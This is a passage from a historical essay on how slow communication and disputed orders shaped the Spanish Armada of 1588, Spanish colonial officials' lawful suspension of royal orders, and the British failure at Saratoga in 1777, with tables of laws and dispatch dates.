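Medina Sidonia and Parma came closest to settling the matter at Dunkirk, apparently on 9 August, when Don Jorge Manrique, the fleet's inspector-general, arrived with Medina Sidonia's letters. Manrique asked Parma either to help capture the Isle of Wight or to join the battle. Parma called in experienced sailors, who told Manrique that Parma's boats could not make a voyage of seven or eight days. They were still talking when the Prince of Ascoli arrived from the fleet in a small boat and told them about the fireships.

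Philip could have corrected the misunderstanding by ordinary post. At the usual courier speed, Parma's letter of 22 June should have reached him in early July. The fleet was still at Corunna, and he had answered a letter from there within a week. He therefore had time before the fleet sailed on 22 July to tell Medina Sidonia that Parma could not come out. Medina Sidonia's letter of 30 July suggests that Philip either did not tell him this or did not make it clear enough.

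On 24 June Medina Sidonia also warned Philip that the fleet was weaker than the enemy, that hardly anyone aboard knew their duties, and that even with Parma's army it would be too weak. He recommended coming to honourable terms with England, but Philip told him to get back to sea.

### Would instant messages have saved the plan?

If the same letters had arrived instantly, they could have solved the problem of the missing 48 hours. Parma would have known on 4 August that the fleet was off the Isle of Wight. He did not want to load his men early, because the boats were so cramped that the troops would "rot, and die" if they stayed aboard for long. But if he had started loading that day, they could all have been aboard when the fleet anchored on the 6th.

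The boats would still have had to get out of harbour. Parma expected the enemy ships off his coast to leave once the Spanish fleet arrived. The English squadron guarding against his crossing did leave to join the main fleet near Calais. But Jorge Manrique wrote on 11 August that forty ships from Dutch-held Flushing were cruising within sight of Dunkirk. Parma had said that four ships would be enough to sink all his boats.

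Parma also blamed the weather, which no message could have changed. He wrote that the wind would have kept him in port even if the sea had been clear, and that it had stopped him from sending the powder, shot and pilots Medina Sidonia had asked for. He was defending himself, but other evidence partly supports him. The Spanish narrative mentions a strong westerly gale after the fireship attack, and the wind had already carried the burning ships towards the anchored fleet.

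If Parma could not put to sea at once, the fleet needed somewhere to wait, but it had no deep-water port. On 7 August Medina Sidonia warned that the currents and lack of shelter would force him to leave at the first sign of bad weather. He could not cruise nearby either, because his heavy ships always drifted downwind of the English.

Instant messages might have helped most at the Isle of Wight. If Medina Sidonia had learned there that Parma could not come out to fight, he might have kept to his plan to wait off the island instead of sailing on to an open anchorage. But the English attacked him off the island on 4 August. To wait there, he would have had to seize a safe anchorage and hold it while his ammunition ran down, and the Dutch would still have been outside Dunkirk.

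Even if the two forces had met, they would have faced an English fleet that was learning how to damage the Spanish ships. The English had done little damage in the Channel, where they mostly fired from long range. At Gravelines they came much closer, and one of their ships, the *Vanguard*, fired 500 rounds. Parker calculates that the Spanish *Trinidad de Escala* fired 38 shots from 22 guns that day. Spanish crews expected to fire one salvo and then board the enemy, but the English ships were fast enough to avoid being boarded, and clumsy Spanish gun carriages made reloading in battle very hard. Parma's barges, full of soldiers, would have had to cross with these English ships still nearby.

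However, not all English officials thought the danger was over. After Gravelines, Drake still hoped only that Parma and Medina Sidonia "shall not shake hands this few days" (*Letter from Sir Francis Drake to Sir Francis Walsingham*). Valentine Dale, an English peace negotiator, had been more confident in June, when he thought the English could easily scatter Parma's boats if they kept a close watch. Parker thinks Elizabeth's government could hardly have kept Parma's army from London if it had joined the fleet and secured a foothold in Kent, so he considers that the plan came within a few hours of success. That estimate makes most sense if loading the troops was the main obstacle, but he also argues that the meeting required command of the sea, which the Spanish never had.

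Instant messages would have made more difference if the two commanders could have used them from the spring. Medina Sidonia would have asked Parma to bring his army out to meet the fleet and learned within minutes that he could not. They could then have asked the king for a port, for shallow-draught warships to fight the Dutch, or for permission to call off the invasion. But Philip already knew about Parma's objection and Medina Sidonia's doubts and had gone ahead anyway, so faster messages would have helped only if they had also changed his mind.

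### Who was to blame?

Many people in 1588 blamed Parma. Juan Manrique, who was with the troops in Flanders, wrote on 11 August that when they came to embark, the boats were unfinished and had no guns or food. A report forwarded from Rouen said that the Flemish ships would not be ready for another fortnight because the officials in charge had been busy stealing, and that Parma had thrown away his reputation. A postscript added that English negotiators were pleased with how little he had done, "either out of jealousy of Medina or otherwise". If jealousy were the reason, the invasion would have failed through a principal-agent problem, because Parma would have put his rivalry with Medina before the king's purpose.

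The evidence for this is poor. The suggestion of jealousy came through the enemy, in a report that also falsely said the Spanish had captured Drake. Juan Manrique excused Parma, saying he had worked harder than anyone, and blamed seamen and officials who wanted the war to continue. The missing guns do not count against Parma, since he had always said that his boats could only carry men. The charges of unfinished boats and missing food are more serious, and Parma admitted that he was short of money and sailors. Parker relies on the records of Parma's fleet, which list 46 hired or requisitioned ships and 170 barges and show that Parma kept them ready from September 1587 until the end of August 1588. Macpherson describes Parker's verdict in *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* as a partial exoneration.

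By Macpherson's account, the same book puts more of the responsibility on Medina Sidonia, who misread his instructions more than once and expected too much of his messengers. Between 31 July and 6 August he sent Parma seven messengers and counted on each to travel very fast, although the English were in the Channel and France was sliding into civil war. But it was natural to read an order to "join hands" as a promise that each side would move toward the other. He had also told Parma in June exactly what he expected, so his mistake was not hidden. Parker credits him with assembling the fleet in three months and bringing it to Calais almost intact. Macpherson thinks calling him the wrong man in the wrong place goes too far.

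In his article, Parker mainly blames King Philip as an "armchair strategist" who imposed a plan that none of his experts had proposed and stifled their criticism by assuring them that God would help. Motley also criticized Philip harshly, but for his habits rather than his strategy. In *History of the United Netherlands, 1588c*, he complained that the king often supervised only the pettiest details and wrote comments of "astounding triviality" in the margins of dispatches.

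Macpherson is less willing to blame a single cause. He lists several and suggests that chance was perhaps the biggest. Bad luck did play a part, but Philip had made the plan unusually vulnerable to it by sending a large fleet to wait on an open coast without a port. He was also the only one of the three to receive both commanders' accounts of what they expected, and he had them while the fleet was still in Spain.

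## How could Spanish officials lawfully refuse a royal order?

Medina Sidonia warned Philip II about the Armada, but Philip sent it anyway. A viceroy in Mexico City or Lima who thought a royal order was a mistake, however, could say "obedezco pero no cumplo" ("I obey but I do not execute"), put the order aside and write to the king to explain why.

In law, obeying a royal order meant acknowledging the king's right to give it, and executing it meant doing what it said. An official who refused to obey was a rebel, but one who obeyed without executing was asking the king to reconsider, through a petition that lawyers called a *suplicación*. Ordinary appeals usually went to a higher authority, while a suplicación went back to whoever had issued the order.

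### What the law allowed

*Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan 2018), the Spanish translation of a 1960 article, traces the formula to a Roman legal principle that a prince cannot order an injustice. If an order would cause an injustice, the prince must have lacked some information, and a loyal official should hold the order back until he had supplied it. The official could therefore object without questioning the king's authority or good intentions.

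Medieval Castilians called royal letters that broke the law *cartas desaforadas*. The 1567 compilation of Castilian law still required that a royal letter be "obeyed and not executed" if it ordered something that was against the law and harmed someone's rights. The crown took this rule to America. *Palabras que no fueron olvidadas* (Angeli, 2012) quotes a royal letter of 1508 to Diego Colón, the son of Christopher Columbus. The king wrote that he might have signed orders for the Indies without being well informed. If an order would do harm, Colón was to obey it but not execute it until he had reported back and received new instructions.

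The rule was thus older than the Atlantic mail, and it was not unique to Spain. Ministers of the Austrian Habsburgs, whose letters did not have to cross an ocean, sometimes set orders aside respectfully and sent them back to Vienna, according to *Empire of Justice* (Rosenmüller, 2019). The procedure was useful to any ruler who signed orders about places he knew little about, as Philip did for America. Distance made such orders more common and lengthened the wait for a correction.

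The great compilation of the laws of the Indies, which the crown issued in 1680, put the main rules together in its second book:

| Law (Book II, title 1) | Rule |
|---|---|
| 5 | Officials must execute laws that favour the Indians, even if someone appeals |
| 22 | Officials should not execute an order that someone obtained by telling the king a falsehood or hiding a relevant fact |
| 23, 39 and 40 | Officials should not execute orders that lack the signatures or approval of the Council of the Indies |
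| 24 | Officials must execute royal orders, and may suspend one during an appeal only if executing it would cause "known scandal or irreparable damage" |

Law 24 is much stricter than the formula's reputation suggests. Before taking office, viceroys, judges and governors had to swear to execute the king's orders as soon as they saw them. They could petition against an order, but they normally had to execute it while waiting for an answer. An official who suspended an order without good grounds could lose half his property. No one could use a *suplicación* against the laws in the compilation, because the crown had issued it as a *pragmática*, a royal act with the full force of law.

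An official who suspended an order had to justify himself to the Council of the Indies immediately. The Council could then repeat the order unchanged, amend it in response to his objections or drop it. If it repeated the order, he could use the formula again and hope that the matter would get lost in the bureaucracy. According to Phelan, an exchange of letters between the Council and its officials took one to two years, so two appeals in a row could delay an order for two to four years. But using the formula too often was risky. The Council could reprimand, demote, dismiss or imprison an official who used it unwisely, and Phelan writes that many careers ended in disgrace because officials misjudged how much they could resist.

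### The New Laws in Mexico and Peru

The best-known test of the procedure began on 20 November 1542, when Charles V, Philip's father, signed the New Laws in Barcelona. The laws were partly meant to protect Indigenous people from the holders of *encomiendas*, royal grants that let a settler collect tribute from a group of Indigenous people. In return, the settler was supposed to defend them and have them taught Christianity. Many holders had worked them brutally, and the Indigenous population was falling. The New Laws banned forced personal service and forbade holders to pass their grants on to their heirs.

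Charles sent an inquisitor, Francisco Tello de Sandoval, to apply the laws in New Spain, the viceroyalty centred on Mexico. Tello had them proclaimed in March 1544, but the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, and leading churchmen persuaded him to hold back the clauses that the settlers hated most. The settlers sent representatives to Spain to argue their case, and the heads of the three main religious orders went too. The colony stayed at peace while it waited, and in October 1545 Charles revoked the ban on inheritance.

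Charles chose Blasco Núñez Vela, an elderly and inflexible man, as the first viceroy of Peru. Núñez Vela began to enforce the laws in Panama, before he reached Peru and without consulting the four judges who were to govern with him. The judges wanted to study conditions in Peru first, but he sailed ahead without them. On his way to Lima, he collected hundreds of petitions against the laws and rejected them all.

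Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother Francisco had conquered Peru, became the settlers' leader. On 3 August 1544 he wrote to the judges that the settlers wanted the laws suspended until the king had heard them and issued a second command. He wrote that they would then carry out every order. Most of the judges took his side and had the viceroy arrested, but the viceroy escaped and raised an army. Pizarro's men killed him at the battle of Añaquito on 18 January 1546.

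Differences between the two colonies, besides the use of the formula, may also explain why Peru had a war and Mexico did not. Mendoza had governed New Spain since 1535 with an established *audiencia*, a high court that also advised and checked the viceroy. In Peru, the New Laws created both the office of viceroy and the audiencia of Lima, and the viceroy and the judges were quarrelling before they arrived. The Spaniards in Peru had also just fought a civil war over land and treasure, and they were still armed and resentful. One clause of the New Laws took encomiendas away from the people most to blame for that war, which threatened many of the leading settlers. Mendoza might have faced a rebellion too if he had governed Lima, although Núñez Vela's refusal to listen surely made one more likely.

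Historians disagree about how seriously to take the rebels' legal arguments. Guillermo Lohmann Villena, who wrote a 1977 book about them, thought Pizarro was an ambitious despot who used outdated medieval doctrines as an excuse. Angeli replies that the doctrines were not outdated. The settlers followed the steps of a suplicación, and the crown accepted that they had. Charles wrote to Pizarro on 16 February 1546 that Pizarro and his followers had not meant to do the crown a disservice, only to escape a harsh viceroy who would not admit their petition.

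It may not have been lawful to suspend the ordinances of 1542. According to Abreu y Abreu, they were the only ordinances for the Indies that had the force of law as a pragmática. If the later rule that pragmáticas could not be suspended by suplicación already applied, Núñez Vela was right to refuse to suspend them. Charles didn't take that view, but he had lost control of Peru and had no army there, so it suited him to treat the rebels as petitioners.

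Núñez Vela had been dead for 29 days when Charles wrote that letter, and the news could not have reached Charles. The viceroy had died three months after Charles revoked the clause on inheritance, and he can hardly have known about the revocation. Pedro de la Gasca, the priest Charles sent to pacify Peru, brought the revocation and a general pardon. His envoy reached Lima on 23 January 1547, nearly thirty months after Pizarro had asked the judges for a suspension.

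The settlers had by then won their appeal, so Pizarro no longer had a legal reason to resist. La Gasca wrote to him that the king had given the settlers what was theirs, and that Pizarro should now give the king his obedience. Pizarro told the envoy that he trusted no man in that land and, when the envoy asked, that he did not trust even the king. He fought on until La Gasca defeated him in April 1548. Instant communication might have prevented the battle at Añaquito, but Pizarro's answer to the envoy suggests that by 1547 no royal concession would have satisfied his aims.

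### Phelan's explanation of why the system worked

Phelan was more interested in the ordinary use of the formula, and he took his main example from Mexico two generations later. An epidemic in 1576–79 had killed a large part of the Indigenous population, leaving fewer people to grow maize. Meanwhile, the number of Spaniards and people of mixed descent was rising, and ranchers had turned much of central Mexico's farmland over to cattle and sheep. The authorities forced Indigenous people to work through a labour draft, the *repartimiento*, but in the early 1590s it could not supply enough workers even for the tasks officials considered most urgent.

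On 24 November 1601 and again on 26 May 1609, the crown issued written orders (*cédulas*) to drastically reduce the work required of Indigenous people. Its reasons were that they were recent converts under the king's special protection, that they were dying of hunger, disease and overwork, and that the colony could not survive without them. Officials in Mexico did not dismiss these reasons, but they thought that with fewer forced labourers the cities, already threatened with hunger, would suffer famine. The viceroys and the audiencia therefore obeyed but did not execute the orders.

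Phelan explained this with a model that the economist Andre Gunder Frank had developed to describe Soviet industry. In Frank's model, superiors give their subordinates conflicting instructions and never make entirely clear which matter most. The subordinates cannot follow them all, so they choose, partly to suit themselves and their circumstances and partly by guessing which instructions their superiors will remember when judging the results. The superiors enforce only some of the rules, and they can change which ones at any time.

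A viceroy of Mexico was at fault under some rule whether he cut the draft of Indigenous labour or kept it. The crown wanted him to protect Indigenous people, but it also wanted a profitable colony, which depended on their labour. Bishops, judges, treasury officials and settlers all pressed him to put their concerns first. If he cut the draft, he might be blamed for a famine. If he kept it, he left a royal order unexecuted, and the Council could punish him for that whenever it liked.

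Phelan thought this gave the system both flexibility and authority. It was flexible because an official who could not follow every order had to choose which to follow, and could adapt to local conditions. It preserved the crown's authority because he could never be sure he was safe, so he had to pay attention to what the king and Council really wanted, which might differ from their latest order. Phelan concluded that the wide gap between law and practice in Spanish America was a necessary part of the system, whereas earlier historians had seen it as a defect.

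He also noticed that distance changed how the model applied. Soviet managers had room to choose because their instructions kept changing. Spanish rules changed slowly, but letters took so long to go back and forth that colonial officials had even more freedom to choose how to respond.

The model explains the labour cédulas well, but it is hard to test. If officials execute an order, that can count as evidence of authority, and if they suspend it, that can count as evidence of flexibility. To test the model properly, a historian would need to know, independently of the outcome, which orders the crown cared about most. The crown issued a second labour cédula seven and a half years after the first, which suggests that it did care about this order. But Phelan reports no punishment for the officials who held the order back, so they may have judged correctly that the crown would tolerate it. He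 presented his article as a trial run for the idea and said it contained little new evidence.

### How the crown checked its officials

Selective enforcement could keep officials attentive only if the crown had some chance of finding out what they were doing, so the crown kept several lines of communication open. The viceroy was the king's representative, but the audiencia, the treasury officials and the church each wrote directly to the Council of the Indies. The crown itself appointed the audiencia's judges and many of the viceroy's other subordinates, so he could neither dismiss them easily nor control what they reported. Their powers also overlapped with his. Phelan quotes the historian Clarence Haring, who thought the crown encouraged this overlap so that no official could become too powerful or too corrupt. The officials might still agree to keep quiet, as in Brendecke's "vigilant triangle",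 and the Council had to read several accounts of every dispute.

The crown had two formal ways to call officials to account. One was the *residencia*, a public review at the end of a term of office. Almost all crown appointees except the clergy had to undergo it. A special judge invited complaints, heard the official's defence and passed sentence. Serious misconduct could bring heavy fines, confiscation of property or prison. The Council reviewed the sentences and often changed or reversed them. Phelan takes this as a sign that some judges were biased, or that some of the accused had influential friends at court.

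A *visita* was a secret investigation that the crown could order at any time during an official's term, usually when it was unhappy about something in particular. It could cover one official or an entire viceroyalty, and an inspector general could question anyone, including the viceroy. While an inspector general was there, it was unclear whether he or the viceroy was in charge.

Some officials thought little of both procedures. The Marquis of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared them to gusts of wind in the street, which stir up dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. But they could still end a career. Francisco Garzarón, who inspected the audiencia of Mexico City between 1716 and 1727, suspended one of its judges in 1719 on several charges, including buying a house in the city. The crown disliked such purchases because a judge with local property might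 start to favour his neighbours. The judge produced a royal cédula of 1663 that allowed him to buy it. The Council's prosecutor answered in 1724 that the compilation of 1680 had cancelled earlier cédulas, and the king and Council convicted him. Rosenmüller uses the case to show how royal law was gaining ground over other sources, but it also fits Phelan's model well, because the judge had written permission from one king and still could not be sure that another would honour it.

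Neither procedure made up for slow communication. A residencia took place only at the end of an official's term. An inspector could intervene earlier, but the crown first had to hear that something was wrong, choose someone and send him across the ocean. Both worked mainly by making officials aware that they might be judged years later.

### Who paid for the flexibility

The orders that officials suspended in 1544, 1601 and 1609 would all have protected Indigenous people, and the suspensions mainly benefited the Spaniards who lived off their work. Law 5 of the later compilation, which required laws in favour of the Indians to be executed despite any appeal, seems to be a response to this problem. But the test in Law 24 worked against Law 5. It covered irreparable damage from executing an order but not from leaving it unexecuted, such as the deaths of people from overwork while the Council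 waited for a letter from Mexico.

The case for suspension in Mexico had some merit, even if it was partly a cover for greed. If the cities had starved, the Indigenous people living there would have starved too, and an official on the spot could judge that risk better than the Council could. But the same official socialised with the landowners who wanted the labour. The Council had to rely largely on people in Mexico to tell it whether the danger of famine was real, and many of them would lose money if it insisted on the reform.

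Officials could also justify their actions by citing sources outside royal law. Rosenmüller describes a legal system in which judges weighed the king's orders against Roman law, church law, the Bible, local custom and natural law (roughly, what was reasonable). Custom sometimes helped Indigenous communities, since the crown recognised it and much of their landholding rested on it. But an usher at the audiencia of Mexico City told Garzarón's inquiry that natural law entitled him to charge Indigenous people more than the official fee, because he had a lot of work and no salary.

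### Orders that began as petitions

Phelan mostly described orders coming down from Spain and officials deciding what to do with them, but he suggested that historians also study communication in the other direction. *We, the King*, a more recent study of sixteenth-century royal decrees, does this and argues that nearly all of them began with a petition from one of the king's subjects. Ministers often copied the wording of a successful petition straight into the decree. Both rich and poor people petitioned, and the system was in principle open to every free Christian subject, though it was often unequal in practice.

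In one of the book's examples, Augustinian friars in Peru in the 1580s wanted to keep men of mixed Spanish and Indigenous descent out of the priesthood. Pedro Rengifo travelled to Spain with an impressive file of documents to argue for admitting them, and he won. The ministers showed no clear preference and mostly responded to what the two sides put before them.

Petitions also help to explain why there were so many royal orders. By 1629, according to one official's estimate, the Council had made about 400,000 individual rulings. If most orders began as somebody's request, conflicts between them were to be expected, because the crown had granted requests from different people at different times. Some later writers imagined the Habsburgs as tyrants who devised all these orders themselves, and described the formula as one of the few defences their subjects had.

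On this view, a suspension often gave the other side a chance to be heard. Law 22 also makes more sense, since an order obtained by a false report must have started with somebody's report. The settlers of Peru saw the New Laws this way. One of their lawyers wrote in 1546 that the emperor had meant well, but that churchmen who claimed to know the Indies thoroughly had misinformed him. This argument was convenient for the settlers, and the churchmen had been right that encomienda holders were abusing people, but even after hearing both sides the crown could give way to the one that was better armed.

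Other historians go further and question whether the monarchy had a single centre. Jorge Cáceres Riquelme, who translated Phelan's article, compares it in his preface with work on "polycentric monarchies", which treats the American territories as centres with some autonomy and the power to negotiate. Phelan called them colonies, but these historians tend to see them as kingdoms attached to the crown of Castile. Viceroys were not a colonial invention. When the Bourbon dynasty came to the Spanish throne in 1701, only two of the king's ten viceroyalties, New Spain and Peru, were in America, and the others were in Spain and the Mediterranean (Eissa-Barroso, 2017, *The Spanish Monarchy and the Creation of the Viceroyalty of New Granada*).

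If Mexico was a kingdom that negotiated with its king, a suspended order looks less like a failure of command, because the king and his subjects there had not yet agreed on it. This describes the position of Mexico's Spanish elite quite well, but not that of the people in the labour draft, who had far less say in which orders the viceroy chose to carry out.

The Bourbon kings wanted more direct control. Eissa-Barroso describes how Philip V's ministers tried to recover powers that the Habsburgs had left to the councils and local elites. They abolished viceroys in much of Spain. In 1717 they created a new viceroyalty in northern South America, which they abolished in 1723 and restored in 1739. The old formula outlasted these reforms and still appeared in a royal order of 1817.

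## Why did the British armies of 1777 fail to support each other?

On 20 August 1777 General John Burgoyne, who was leading a British army south from Canada, wrote to London that he would have preferred to halt but his orders did not allow it. British generals had no equivalent of the formula that let Spanish officials suspend an order and appeal to the king. Burgoyne marched on, and on 17 October he surrendered at Saratoga, in New York. The main British army in America was then in Philadelphia, more than 200 miles away. Clements Library's *Saratoga Background, 1777* describes the American victory as a turning point because it convinced France that the Americans could win the war.

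### The river and the commanders

The Hudson River flows south past Albany to New York City, which the British had held since September 1776. A short journey overland connects the upper Hudson to Lake George and Lake Champlain, which lead on to Canada, so an army could go most of the way from Montreal to New York by water. If the British held this whole route, they could hope to cut New England off from the other rebel colonies. Coordinated marches through the region were possible, since three British armies had converged on Montreal in 1760, one of them along this route.

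American forts blocked the Hudson River in the Highlands, a range of hills about fifty miles north of New York City. The Mohawk River joins the Hudson from the west just above Albany, which gave the British a second invasion route from Canada.

Lord George Germain directed the land war from London as American Secretary, the minister for the colonies. Sir William Howe was commander in chief at New York, with Sir Henry Clinton as his second in command. Sir Guy Carleton governed Canada and commanded the army there. Burgoyne served under Carleton in 1776, then went home for the winter and asked the king for active service. He returned in command of the invasion that Carleton had wanted to lead.

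In August 1776, Germain wrote to Carleton ordering him to stay in Quebec and send Burgoyne or another officer south to join Howe. The officer carrying the order entered the Gulf of St Lawrence three times, failed to reach Quebec and took the letter back to England. Carleton probably received it when Burgoyne landed on 6 May 1777, more than eight months after Germain wrote it.

### Five plans for one campaign

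*Saratoga*, a military history of the campaign, points out that Howe wrote his first plan on 30 November 1776, while George Washington's army was retreating across New Jersey. He hoped to finish the war in a year. One army of 10,000 men would march from Rhode Island towards Boston, and another 10,000 would go up the Hudson to Albany. A further 8,000 would keep Washington occupied in New Jersey, and 7,000 would guard Rhode Island and New York. He would attack Philadelphia in the autumn and the far south in the winter.

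| Date | Author | Main aim | Troops needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1776 | Howe | Boston and Albany, then Philadelphia | 35,000, including 15,000 reinforcements |
| 20 December 1776 | Howe | Pennsylvania, with the march on Boston postponed | 19,000 |
| 20 January 1777 | Howe | Philadelphia, by land through New Jersey and perhaps also by sea | 15,000 to 20,000 reinforcements |
| 28 February 1777 | Burgoyne | Fort Ticonderoga, then Albany or the Connecticut River | at least 8,000 regulars, 2,000 Canadians and 1,000 Native American warriors |
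| 2 April 1777 | Howe | Pennsylvania, by sea only | about 21,000, including 3,000 American loyalists |

Howe's figures and most of his dates come from *The Narrative of Lieut. Gen. Sir William Howe*, his defence before a committee of the House of Commons in 1779. Burgoyne published his own plan, orders and letters a year later in *A state of the expedition from Canada*. Both men were protecting their reputations, so the letters are better evidence than the speeches. For example, Howe said in 1779 that he had learned of the capture of Ticonderoga from a letter by Burgoyne. But in the surviving original of his reply, *William Howe Letter to John Burgoyne, July 17, 1777*, he wrote that he had heard the news from the American army.

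Howe offered the December plan in case his reinforcements did not arrive, and most of them did not. In January Germain promised 7,800 men and hoped they would bring the army close to 35,000. Howe had asked for nearly twice as many to reach the same total, so he and Germain must have been counting differently. Howe counted only soldiers fit for duty, and he suspected Germain had included the sick and the prisoners of war. After Germain's letter reached him on 9 March, Howe decided he was too weak to keep his supply line open across New Jersey and would have to go by sea. By then Germain had reduced the promise to 2,900 men, but Howe did not learn this until May.

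Burgoyne's plan began with Ticonderoga, at the southern end of Lake Champlain. If his only task was to join Howe, he would go on to Albany. He also suggested that he might take Albany, open the route to New York City and stay on the Hudson, so that Howe could use "his whole force to the southward". Or he could turn east and meet troops from Rhode Island on the Connecticut River. He wanted permission to send the army round by sea if the land route proved too dangerous. A smaller force under Lieutenant Colonel Barry St Leger would come down the Mohawk as a diversion.

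### The letters

| Sent | From and to | Received | Days | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1776 | Howe to Germain | 30 December | 30 | First plan |
| 20 December 1776 | Howe to Germain | 23 February 1777 | 65 | Second plan |
| 14 January 1777 | Germain to Howe | 9 March | 54 | No decision yet; 7,800 men |
| 3 March | Germain to Howe | 8 May | 66 | Approves the attack on Pennsylvania; 2,900 men |
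| 26 March | Germain to Carleton | probably 6 May | 41 | Burgoyne is to force his way to Albany and serve under Howe |
| 26 March (copy) | Germain's office to Howe | 5 June | 71 | The same orders, with no instructions for Howe |
| 2 April | Howe to Germain | probably by 10 May | up to 38 | He will go by sea; encloses his letter of 5 April to Carleton |
| 18 May | Germain to Howe | 16 August | 90 | Approves again; trusts Howe will finish in time to help the northern army |
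| 2 July | Burgoyne to Howe | 15 July | 13 | Report from the northern army |
| 17 July | Howe to Burgoyne | by 20 August | up to 34 | He is going to Pennsylvania |
| 30 July | Burgoyne to Germain | 24 September | 56 | He has reached the Hudson |
| 20 August | Burgoyne to Germain | probably by 31 October | up to 72 | He has had no help and feels bound to go on |

The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, confirms the arrival on 8 May. Its 10 May issue printed a letter Howe wrote on 1 April, and his plan of 2 April probably came by the same ship. Howe's own statement is the only evidence for the date of 16 August.

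### The campaign

Burgoyne started well. The Americans abandoned Ticonderoga on 6 July, and he reached the far end of the lake the same day. But according to American Heritage's *Burgoyne and America's Destiny*, his army then took twenty days to cover the 23 miles to Fort Edward on the Hudson, through swamps and woods where the Americans had felled thousands of trees across the route. The soldiers had to build forty bridges.

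Lack of supplies then kept Burgoyne on the upper Hudson for six weeks. After fifteen days of hauling in early August, his men had brought forward only four days' food beyond what they were eating. He sent about 500 men to seize cattle and wagons at Bennington, where local militia overwhelmed them and drove off their reinforcements. He reported about 400 men lost, while American Heritage puts the figure at 900. Meanwhile, St Leger besieged Fort Stanwix on the Mohawk but failed to take it. Carleton declined to provide a garrison for Ticonderoga, so Burgoyne left 910 of his 6,740 regular soldiers there.

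Howe sailed from New York on 23 July with nearly 14,000 men. He reached the mouth of the Delaware River a week later, judged it too dangerous to land there and sailed round to Chesapeake Bay. He took Philadelphia in September. His voyage puzzled the Americans as well. *Naval Documents of The American Revolution* (1986) includes an order of 1 August for an American division to hurry back towards the Hudson, because the writer believed the fleet was really going there.

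Howe left Clinton with about 8,500 men in New York. Clinton could attack if he had the chance, but his main task was to defend the city. On 30 July Howe added that a diversion to help Burgoyne would be useful if New York remained safe. In *Henry Clinton Mask Letter to John Burgoyne, August 18, 1777*, Clinton wrote that his force was too small for any effective diversion, and that Howe's move was "the worst he could take". The full letter looks cheerful, but a sheet with a hole cut in it, laid over the page, shows only the real message. Willcox (1962), in *Too Many Cooks*, dates the letter to 10 August and writes that it never reached Burgoyne.

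Few messages got through. Burgoyne wrote on 20 August that the Americans had hanged two of his messengers, that he did not know whether any of the others had arrived, and that he had received only one letter from Howe, the letter of 17 July. Howe had written it on two narrow strips of paper to fit inside a quill. He had heard that the Americans had caught another messenger with a letter hidden in a wooden canteen. New York was less than 200 miles from Burgoyne's camp, but the Americans held the land between them. Parma and Medina Sidonia had faced a similar problem in 1588.

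Burgoyne crossed the Hudson in mid-September with about 6,000 men. On 19 September he fought the Americans at Freeman's Farm and kept the ground, but lost about 600 men he could not replace. Clinton finally moved up the river in October and captured the Highland forts on the 6th. The next day Burgoyne attacked again, lost another 600 men and fell back to Saratoga. Clinton sent General John Vaughan farther up the river, but Vaughan had not reached Albany when Burgoyne surrendered.

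On 8 October Howe ordered Clinton to send troops to Pennsylvania, and the next day he insisted that they be sent even if Clinton had already started up the Hudson. Willcox reconstructs the movements of the dispatch ships and concludes that Howe almost certainly knew what Clinton was doing. People in New York soon said that Howe had meant to cripple Clinton's expedition, which Clinton claimed not to believe. The order came too late to decide Burgoyne's fate, but it suggests that even then Howe put his own campaign first.

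### Two approvals in one month

Howe's second plan reached Germain on 23 February, and Burgoyne finished his five days later. Germain approved Howe's on 3 March and sent Burgoyne towards Albany on 26 March. He had both plans when he made these decisions, so faster ships would not have given him any more information about the conflict between them.

In Germain's defence, the conflict was less obvious in March than it later became. In his letter of 20 January, Howe planned to march his main body through New Jersey to Philadelphia, which is only about a hundred miles from New York. Germain could imagine that Howe would take the city early in the season and then turn north. But in his orders to Carleton, Germain assumed that Burgoyne and St Leger would join Howe at Albany, without specifying who would open the lower Hudson or when.

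By about 10 May Germain had less excuse. In a letter of 2 April, Howe told him that the army would go by sea and that he no longer expected to end the war that year. In the enclosed letter to Carleton, Howe warned that he would probably be in Pennsylvania when the northern army entered New York, and would probably have no troops to spare for the Hudson at the start of the campaign.

Germain could have told Howe to leave more men with Clinton, or warned Burgoyne that he might be alone. Burgoyne had reached Quebec 41 days after the date of his orders. At that speed, a warning dated 18 May would have arrived there on 28 June, before the attack on Ticonderoga. Instead, Germain approved Howe's plan again and told Howe he trusted it would leave time to cooperate with the northern army. Howe complained that Germain had answered his figures with "delusive hopes".

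Under the king, only Germain had authority over all the generals from the start. He had placed Burgoyne under Howe's command, but Burgoyne's orders were to use his own judgement until he heard from Howe. Howe treated the northern army as able to look after itself until it reached Albany.

### The letter that never left London

Germain told Carleton on 26 March that he would write to Howe by the first packet ship. Howe told the Commons that this letter "was never sent", and according to a famous story, its absence caused the British defeat at Saratoga.

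The version in which Germain left an order unsigned comes from Lord Shelburne, an opposition politician who later became prime minister. His great-grandson, Edmond Fitzmaurice, published it from his papers a century after the event, in *Life of William, Earl of Shelburne* (1875). In Shelburne's telling, Germain stopped at his office to sign the dispatches on his way to the country. The clerks had not finished the clean copy of the one for Howe. Germain would not wait, and everyone then forgot about it.

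William Knox, an undersecretary in Germain's department, was in the room and remembered it differently. In his account, which American Heritage quotes, there was no letter to sign. Knox pointed out that nobody had written to Howe about the plan or what the government expected of him. Germain objected that his "poor horses" would have to stand in the street while he wrote. Germain's other deputy, D'Oyly, offered to write to Howe and enclose copies of Burgoyne's instructions, and Germain left satisfied.

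Knox's version is better evidence than Shelburne's, because Knox was a witness and Shelburne was a political opponent of Germain who heard the story from others. Knox's version also fits what Howe received on 5 June, a copy of the orders to Carleton with no explanation. D'Oyly may have sent the enclosure and forgotten the letter. But Knox calls Germain "Lord Sackville", a title Germain received only in 1782, so Knox was probably writing at least five years after the events.

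Neither version shows that Germain meant to order Howe to Albany. Germain approved the attack on Pennsylvania on 3 March and again on 18 May, so an order to go north between those dates would have contradicted both letters. The missing letter might have told Howe more clearly that Burgoyne would need help, but Howe knew where Burgoyne was going by 5 June, almost seven weeks before he sailed. Howe later used the lack of instructions in his defence, arguing that if he had gone up the Hudson, ministers could have accused him of acting without orders.

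### What the Atlantic delay did

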